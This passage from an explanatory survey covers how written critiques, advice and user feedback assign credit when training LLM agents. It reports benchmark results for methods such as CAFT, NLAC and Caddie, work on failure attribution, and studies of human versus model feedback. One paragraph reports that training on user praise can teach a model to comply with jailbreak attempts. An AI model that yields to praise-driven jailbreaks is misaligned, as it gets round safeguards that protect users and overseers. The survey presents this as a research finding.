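| Gemma 4 E2B, τ²-Bench | 24.5 | 35.9 | 37.0 | 42.6 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, WebShop | 43.1 | 54.6 | 55.9 | 60.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, τ²-Bench | 42.4 | 49.7 | 49.3 | 53.2 | 52.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, WebShop | 42.1 | 59.2 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 62.6 |
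| Gemma 4 31B, τ²-Bench | 65.1 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B, WebShop | 53.1 | 59.6 | 57.9 | 60.4 | 61.0 |
| Average | 42.8 | 51.2 | 52.5 | 57.4 | 59.5 |

On average, corrected actions added 8.4 points, leaving the mistake in view added 1.3, and the critique added another 7.0. Much of that 7.0 comes from Nemotron on WebShop, and without that result the critique added 4.9 points. Several of the smaller gaps could be chance, since there were 60 τ²-Bench tasks and 100 WebShop tasks, but the critique helped in all eight cases.

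Training on the critique alone beat training on the corrected action alone in every case, though the student never saw the right action as a separate target. This is surprising because nobody tells the student during use that it has just made a mistake, so it never has to produce a critique. The benefit must reach its ordinary actions through shared weights, as it does when a policy is trained to predict comments. Zeng and colleagues have no theory of why this works.

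The gains depended heavily on the expert having information the student lacked. When the expert had only the student's information, success on τ²-Bench fell by an average of 7.5 points for the three smaller students. For Gemma 4 E2B it fell from 46.6% to 34.2%, slightly below the result for well-informed corrections without critique. Gemma 4 31B gained 4.3 points on τ²-Bench and 7.9 on WebShop even when it reviewed its own attempts, but again with access to the reference solutions.

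Imitating the expert's own successful trajectories was much less reliable than CAFT. On τ²-Bench, imitation slightly beat CAFT for two of the three smaller students. On WebShop, it cut success to 15–19%, below the untrained models, because the students copied the expert's searching and often ran out of turns without buying anything. After 300 steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO on τ²-Bench, Nemotron scored about 5 points higher when it started from CAFT than when it started from the original model or from imitation of the expert.

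### A written value for each action

CAFT needs an expert with the answers. Natural Language Actor-Critic (NLAC), by Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), trains a model to write its own evaluations from experience. In ordinary actor-critic methods, the critic learns Q(s, a), the expected reward after taking action a in situation s. It does so with a Bellman backup, which pulls each value towards the reward just received plus the value of the next action:

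Q(s_t, a_t) ← r_t + Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})

NLAC uses written predictions to pass information about the final result back through the trajectory. The model writes a short description of what it predicts will happen after an action. To train this prediction, NLAC takes what happened next, has the model describe the future from there, and merges the two into a new description that gives more weight to the immediate result. The model then learns to produce the merged description one step earlier.

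In the sales example, the description at step 19 would start to mention the failed submission, and later updates would pass this information back towards step 4. At step 4, the critic might then write that orders near midnight will be assigned to the wrong day. The model uses this evaluation to rewrite its action, and the policy trains on the rewrite a′ with the loss −log π(a′ | s). As in self-distillation from critiques, the policy learns to take the better action without reading the evaluation. One model serves as the policy, critic and rewriter, with a different prompt for each role.

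The table shows success rates after training Qwen2.5-7B. In 20 Questions, the agent must identify a hidden object. The customer-service tasks come from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, and training included only retail tasks.

| Method | Hard maths | 20 Questions | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 52.3% | 17.2% | 31% | 14% |
| GRPO | 52.5% | 18.4% | 32% | 11% |
| Rewriting after reading four other attempts, with no critique | 57.1% | 10.4% | 24% | 14% |
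| Written critic that picks the best of several actions | 56.4% | 24.2% | 29% | 19% |
| NLAC | 56.2% | 26.0% | 42% | 22% |

On retail tasks, the written critic helped only when the model could rewrite its action. When the same kind of critic only ranked actions, which a numerical score could also do, the model succeeded slightly less often than with PPO. In 20 Questions, ranking worked nearly as well as rewriting, perhaps because a model can easily generate several good questions. The maths problems involve a single action, so there is no credit to divide between steps.

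With QwQ-32B, a larger model, NLAC's advantage shrank. It won 32.1% of games against GRPO's 25.6%, but its lead was smaller on retail tasks (56% against PPO's 52%) and airline tasks (43% against 41%). With 500 test scenarios of each kind, the retail and airline gaps could be due to chance.

Hong and colleagues also measured how well the critics predicted the outcome. They had a separate model turn each evaluation into a probability of success, then calculated how much of the variation in results those probabilities explained. On retail tasks, the written critic explained 33%, while a critic that outputs a number, trained on the same trajectories, explained 41%. The written critic's evaluations still helped to train a better policy, although they predicted success less accurately. Hong and colleagues prove that written values can preserve the order of the true ones, but only under assumptions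 that they acknowledge are hard to guarantee.

### Advice for an agent that stays the same

*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) describes Caddie, a method that trains a critic to advise an agent during a task. Training changes the advice but not the agent's weights, so the agent is no better than before once the critic is removed.

During training, the agent works up to a randomly chosen step, and the critic writes 16 different pieces of advice. The agent then continues once with each. A piece of advice gets a reward of 1 if the agent finishes the task and 0 if it doesn't, and a variant of GRPO makes successful advice more likely. All 16 continuations start from the same point, so differences in their results come from the advice and from chance. Nobody has to label individual steps or write example critiques. After training, the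 agent decides when to ask for advice, up to three times per task.

The main test was MuSiQue, a set of questions that require evidence from several passages. Polezhaev and colleagues trained the critic, Qwen3-4B, with an agent of the same size, then paired it with other agents. The table gives success rates.

| Agent | No critic | Untrained critic | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.6% | 23.3% | 46.9% |
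| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.4% | 34.8% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6% | 45.3% | 55.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6% | 34.4% | 51.0% |

An untrained critic made two of the agents slightly worse, so written advice does not always help. The trained critic helped less when agents searched Wikipedia, where Qwen3.8-27B gained less than a point. Timing also mattered. In one set of runs with Qwen3-4B, giving advice at step 4 instead of step 3 raised success from 17.8% to 30.9%.

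Training the agent itself with reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's success rate to 49.7%, about the same as adding the critic did. When Polezhaev and colleagues then trained a new critic for the improved agent, success reached 63.6%. The advice evidently supplied something that ordinary reward training had not put into the weights. One could try to train it into the weights with context distillation. Polezhaev and colleagues caution that their experiments don't show that written advice is better than numerical scoring; showing that would require a comparison with equal computing budgets.

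### The separate effects of scope and words

Feedback that covers more of an interaction changes which behaviour gets rewarded. A grader comparing single turns can prefer an immediate answer to a useful question, and a longer explanation of the choice wouldn't help if the grader couldn't see what the question led to. Lang's teachers and CollabLLM both improved when feedback covered more of the interaction, but that feedback was still a label or a number, so written feedback can't explain those gains.

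The words in feedback mainly help the policy find a better action once someone knows the current one is bad. CAFT's critiques and corrections each concerned a single action, so the 7.0 points that critiques added came from the words rather than from covering more steps. NLAC's gain over ranking on retail tasks is similar evidence. Win rates for lessons and success rates for shopping aren't comparable, so these results don't show which effect is larger.

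The two also depend on each other. CAFT's expert judged one step at a time but had information about what the whole task required, and much of the benefit disappeared without that information. A clean test would compare numerical and written feedback, each given on single steps and on whole trajectories, all from the same expert. Because that test would cover only one attempt at a time, it wouldn't show the value of telling an agent that it habitually makes assumptions about data it could check.

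### When the critic blames the wrong step

Written critiques can mislead the policy if the critic names the wrong cause. In the sales example, the critic might blame step 14, where the agent started to change the rounding. The policy would then learn to be careful with rounding but keep guessing time zones.

Researchers study this problem as failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error causes the failure. *CoLFA* (2026) separates the step that introduces an error from steps that pass it on and errors that the agent later corrects. By this standard, steps 5–12 pass on the error from step 4, and the misspelling is irrelevant. *DeFA* (2026) adds a counterfactual test of whether a correct action at that step, followed by sensible later steps, would have turned failure into success.

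Language models are only moderately good at identifying the step where a run went wrong. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested three models on 311 runs of a text game, each 30 steps long with one deliberately inserted error. GPT-4.1 named the right step in 58.8% of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. Guessing would succeed in about 3%. On 55 runs where agents had failed without an inserted error, GPT-4.1 was right 54.5% of the time, though it had to judge each run as it unfolded, without seeing the end.

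Training a critic on labelled errors can make it less reliable. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small models on the text game, and their accuracy rose to almost 100%. But researchers had inserted the errors in a way that left no written reasoning after the faulty step, and the models had learned to look for where the reasoning stopped. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points. The two untrained judges given the same test lost at most 9 points.

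A critic that is right 55% of the time still assigns blame far more accurately than a failure bit that treats all 20 steps alike. But with a failure bit, blame that falls on good steps tends to cancel as data accumulates, because those steps also occur in successful attempts. If a critic habitually blames the last visible symptom, it will do so in every run, and more data will reinforce that error in the policy.

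A trainer can check a diagnosis by going back to step 4, making the correction and letting the agent continue. If opening the schema raises the chance of success from 10% to 60%, about a dozen runs of each version will usually show the difference. Caddie builds this check into training by rewarding advice only when the agent succeeds. Advice with a mistaken explanation can still earn the reward if it happens to help the agent succeed.

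A failed run may also have no single decisive step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that labels for the decisive step are often ambiguous, and *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows several failure-inducing steps per run. The sales agent could have saved its task at step 13 by asking why the tests failed. A critique of that step would also be useful for training, though a benchmark that accepts only step 4 would count it as wrong.

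### Systems of several models

When a system consists of several models, credit assignment also has to identify which of them to change. A preference label can update more than one. Suppose one model writes a search query q and another writes an answer y. The probability of the whole output is then a product:

π(q, y | x) = π₁(q | x) · π₂(y | x, q)

The logarithm in the DPO loss turns this product into a sum with a separate term for each model. According to the survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), the SysDPO method uses such a decomposition to fine-tune several components together. The first model's terms still cancel when both outputs share a query.

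*Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (2026) uses an AI coach to score every action of every agent, so the agents can learn from the scores even when the whole task fails. Each agent has its own weights, so improving one can't damage another's abilities.

Written feedback in such systems is more often used to revise the text that guides a model than to update the model's weights. *NLPG* (2026) traces a failure back through the recorded steps to the responsible module and stores a written correction for that module to use later. *LangMARL* (2026) uses a central critic that reads the whole trajectory and writes a separate assessment for each agent, which then guides changes to that agent's written policy. Fine-tuning BlenderBot 2's two modules on refinements is an exception because it updates their weights.

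Both written methods depend on identifying the component at fault, which can be difficult. Xu and Gao also tested GPT-4.1 on Aegis, a benchmark that asks which agents in a conversation were at fault. GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% under a measure that gives partial credit, but blaming every agent scored 49.2%. It named exactly the right agents in 20.7% of conversations. In most of the others, corrections sent to the agents it named would have changed an agent that had done nothing wrong or missed one that was at fault.

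## Who gives the feedback and how far it can be trusted

Language models wrote most of the critiques in the experiments so far. A model can comment on any number of outputs cheaply, while people comment rarely and often vaguely. But model-written comments are a good substitute for human ones only if they contain what a person would have pointed out.

### Human and GPT-3.5 comments on the same answers

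Yuan and colleagues tested this by adding individual comments to the criteria in the refiner's prompt, first using human comments and then GPT-3.5's comments on the same answers. The system results below are from the test split.

| Comment given to the refiner | Refinements: satisfaction | Refinements: helpfulness | Refinements: groundedness | Trained system: satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, criteria only | 76.5 | 83.5 | 39.2 | 55.7 |
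| Human | 74.6 | 81.1 | 40.1 | 61.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.5 | 90.2 | 32.8 | 54.7 |

GPT-3.5's comments lowered satisfaction with the trained system by one point, whereas human comments did not lower it. Yet the refinements based on GPT-3.5's comments had the highest satisfaction score of the three sets. A developer who scored the refinements individually and trained on the best-scoring set would have ended up with the worst system.

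Groundedness, which measures overlap with the search results, was the only one of the three refinement scores in the table that ranked the sets in the same order as the systems they produced. GPT-3.5 wrote its comments from the conversation, the answer and the criteria, without the search results, so they tended to repeat criteria that the refiner already had. When a user asked for a list of Soviet republics, GPT-3.5 suggested using bullet points, while the human comment pointed out that the answer had left out Azerbaijan and Estonia, which were in the search results.

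This may also explain why the policy learned less from the higher-scoring refinements. GPT-3.5 can write a helpful answer from its own knowledge. A policy with 400 million parameters can't learn that knowledge from 1,000 examples, though it can learn to take answers from the search results.

The human comments drew on information that GPT-3.5 didn't have, and GPT-3.5 is a 2023 model, so the experiment doesn't show that people are better critics than models in general. GPT-3.5's comments also weren't consistently harmful, since they raised satisfaction from 51.4% to 53.1% on the unseen split.

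### What newer models miss

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) uses 500 difficult questions, mostly about code and mathematics, with answers from OpenAI's o3. Gemini 3 Flash made four faulty copies of each answer by swapping a cause and its effect, omitting a vital detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing a condition. For example, a faulty copy might drop the condition from a command to delete inactive accounts, so that it deletes every account. Gemini also wrote a short correction of the kind a user might type.

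A reviser then tried to improve each faulty answer, once with the correction and once without it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether the error was gone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 complaints from real conversations. Finally, Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions of each answer without seeing the feedback. The last column shows how often it chose the revision made with feedback when only that revision had fixed the error.

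| Reviser | Faults | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Planted | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% of 205 |
| Qwen3-8B | Planted | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.8% of 574 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Real | 70% | 89% | 34.0% of 215 |
| Qwen3-8B | Real | 26% | 53% | 54.0% of 274 |

The paper's main text gives slightly lower figures for Qwen3-8B on planted faults, but the gain is similar.

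Feedback helped both revisers, but the judge often missed the improvement. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that models have trouble judging the same errors they have trouble fixing. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose the fixed answer 87.7% of the time if it had been able to fix the error without feedback, and 72.2% of the time if it had needed feedback.

The paper's title overstates this result, because the judge could detect nearly all the planted errors when nothing else differed. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared each original answer with its faulty copy, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time for every type of error. Even if all its mistakes had been on the 205 cases in the first row, it would have been right on over three quarters of them. With the revisions, it was right on only 54.6% of those cases. Revisions also differ in style and layout, and those made without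 feedback contained more such changes. The judge probably overlooked the error among the other differences, which is a weakness of comparisons in general.

Gemini wrote all of the feedback on the planted errors, so they also don't show that feedback has to come from people. Gemini's corrections were useful because it had planted the errors and knew the answers. Its advantage was information, as it was for the expert in CAFT, who could see the reference solution. Users have a similar advantage because they know what they wanted.

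The results on real complaints are closer to ordinary use but less reliable. Human annotators agreed well with the automatic check on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on real complaints (0.24). The check also covered whether a revision did what the user had requested, but only one of the two revisers had seen the request. The researchers did not train a policy on any of these revisions, although they expect the benefit to carry over to training.

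Even very short feedback was useful. Qwen3-8B fixed 59.5% of a subset of the planted errors when told only that the answer was wrong, and 65.9% when told the problem but not the solution. Knowing only that the answer was wrong accounted for about a third of the gain from full feedback.

### Feedback that users give without being asked

Users often react to a bad answer in their next message, and a developer can collect these reactions without asking for them. An earlier paper by the same researchers, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for them in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations. Of 223 conversations that they read, 77 contained feedback, with 101 instances in total:

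- 37 rephrased the request.
- 24 asked for clarification.
- 18 said what was wrong or how to fix it.
- 13 said only that the answer was wrong.
- 9 were praise.

Estimates of how common such feedback is vary widely and depend heavily on what is counted. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found it in more than half of users' messages late in a conversation. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the WildFeedback dataset, which identified feedback in only 3.9% of about a million ChatGPT conversations. The 2024 study excluded conversations with a single exchange, which can't contain feedback, and counted rephrased questions as feedback.

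Automatic detection of feedback is unreliable too. In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had an open model, Mixtral, mark feedback in conversations they had already read. It marked 134 passages, 58 of them correctly, and missed 43 that contained feedback. On the whole collection, it extracted 173,859 examples. At the same accuracy, about 75,000 of these would be real feedback. Liu and colleagues tried a newer model with a better prompt on complete conversations, and it still missed nearly two thirds of the feedback.

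The first attempt to train on such user feedback used only whether it was positive or negative. Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on responses that users had praised, and GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned model to the original 78% of the time. But when they trained on the same number of random responses instead, GPT-4 still preferred the fine-tuned model 75% of the time, so selecting praised responses added little.

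Training a model on praise can also teach it to comply with jailbreak attempts. Liu and colleagues found that many of the prompts that led to praise in the LMSYS data were such attempts, with users praising the model to encourage it to go further.

They then tested whether the content of complaints is more useful. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to questions that had led to complaints, working either from the question alone or from the question, the old answer and the complaint. They trained two small policies on the new answers, and GPT-4 scored the policies on MT-Bench, which has 80 short sets of questions, and on WildBench, which has longer requests.

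| Policy and source of complaints | MT-Bench, question only | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, question only | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral-7B, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved scores in three of the four MT-Bench comparisons and lowered them in all four WildBench comparisons. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a policy that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows those requests less closely.

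In 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues attributed results like these to biased judges. Bias can explain only part of them, because GPT-4 scored both benchmarks. Liu and colleagues also had a reward model compare the two kinds of new answer. It scored those written with the complaint higher 19% of the time when given only the question, and 48% when given the complaint as well. So a grader who doesn't know what the user wanted does undervalue these answers, but including the complaint only brought them about even with the others.

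Another likely cause is that many complaints apply only to the person who made them. The 2026 study gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A policy trained on the vegan recipe as the answer to the original question learns to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. A language model judged that only 47.9% of the real feedback in that study would improve the answer for other users.

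### Why users don't explain what is wrong

Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 users of conversational agents and identified four barriers to useful feedback:

- **Common ground.** The model loses track of the task, and users start a new conversation or do the work themselves.
- **Verifiability.** Users find it hard to check the model's claims, or whether it has acted on their feedback, so they skim the result.
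- **Communication.** Users know that something is wrong but can't put it into words, and the model rarely asks what they mean.
- **Informativeness.** The model does too much or too little, and users reply with something like "try again" and no further detail.

Some of the less experienced users didn't know they could give feedback. People who give up also don't comment on the failure that made them quit, so a collection of comments may underrepresent the worst failures.

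The feedback these users did give was mostly about the latest output, and seldom about how the model worked with them more generally. This supports building system-level feedback from many narrow comments, since users are unlikely to give it directly.

A better interface can help. Sharma and colleagues built FeedbackGPT, which lets users attach comments to passages, compare versions, and open a side conversation with clarifying questions from the model. Twenty people each wrote one document with FeedbackGPT and another with ChatGPT.

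| Feedback messages | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Refer to the goal | 32% | 58% |
| Say what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Are clearly worded | 78% | 85% |
| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |

The difference in clarity could easily be chance. Participants rated the finished documents almost the same for both systems, and nine of the 20 felt the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them. All of them had used conversational agents before, so the study doesn't show whether the interface would help people who don't know that feedback is possible. The study also didn't train a model on the feedback, so we don't yet know whether more detailed comments would produce a better policy.

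### Whose complaints become criteria

Experts can miss a rare complaint before anyone writes a criterion. Yuan and colleagues grouped comments on answers into ten clusters of roughly 1,400 each, and each expert read only 50 comments per cluster. If 14 people had made the same complaint in a typical cluster, each expert would have had a 60% chance of missing it (0.99^50 ≈ 0.6).

Experts can also add preferences of their own. The refiner's instructions limited every answer to twenty words, which may have suited BlenderBot 2's conversational style. But none of the eight groups of complaints was about long answers, and 9.4% of the comments asked for more specific, accurate or complete answers. To guard against this, two people could derive criteria separately and then show the results to the users who had complained.

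Filtering out personal requests carries a similar risk. In the 2026 study, the instructions for identifying feedback that applied to everyone used dislike of the model's tone as an example of a personal preference. A complaint about flattery could therefore be filtered out, even if thousands of users shared it. Whether a complaint is personal depends partly on how many people make it, and a model that reads one conversation at a time can't count them. Grouping similar complaints before deciding which are personal would be safer.

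Preference labels lose minority views in a different way, because a slight preference among many people can cancel a strong need among a few. Suppose 5% of users rely on screen readers and always prefer answers without tables, while everyone else is indifferent. If the graders are a representative sample of users, they will choose the version without a table 52.5% of the time. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of leaving out the table by about 2.7, so the minority does influence the model. But if the other 95% choose the table just 53% of the time, the version without it wins only 49.7% of comparisons, and training no longer favors leaving it out.

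Comments give more weight to strong feelings, because users who slightly prefer tables rarely write in, while a user whose screen reader garbles them has a reason to complain. If the experts respond by banning tables, they impose a minority's need on everyone. They can avoid this by writing a criterion with a condition, such as leaving out tables when the user mentions a screen reader. Preference labels can teach the same rule only if enough of the labelled prompts mention screen readers.

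Hired graders have to choose between responses even when they don't care, while written feedback comes only from users who know how to give it and think it worth the effort. Neither group is automatically representative. A developer can recruit a more balanced group of graders, but has less control over which users write feedback.

### What comments and comparisons cost

The available figures on time measure different tasks, so they allow only a rough comparison. Experts took 14.5 hours to derive the seven criteria for BlenderBot 2. CH-Wang's graders needed 419 seconds to compare each pair of long answers, so they could compare about 125 pairs in the same time. Wu's graders ranked four answers in about six minutes, or one minute for each of the six pairs, which gives about 870 pairs in 14.5 hours. By the earlier calculation, detecting a fault in 10% of responses from a slight preference takes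 about 2,100 comparisons, so reading comments seems to take less time when users can name the fault.

This leaves out the time users spent writing, which Yuan and colleagues don't report. It would be about 159 hours if writing a comment took as long as reading one. But the experts read at most 1,500 of the comments, so a much smaller collection might have produced similar criteria. CH-Wang's experiment showed that graders who are already comparing two answers can add reasons with little extra work.

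Feedback from models is cheaper than feedback from people. Don-Yehiya and colleagues spent about $2,000 on Gemini for roughly 4,000 cases, or 50 cents each, which covered most of the planting of errors, writing of feedback, revising of answers and judging of results. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, one 419-second comparison by a person costs $2.33. One way to save money would be to have models write most of the feedback and pay people to comment where they have information the model lacks, such as what they were trying to do.
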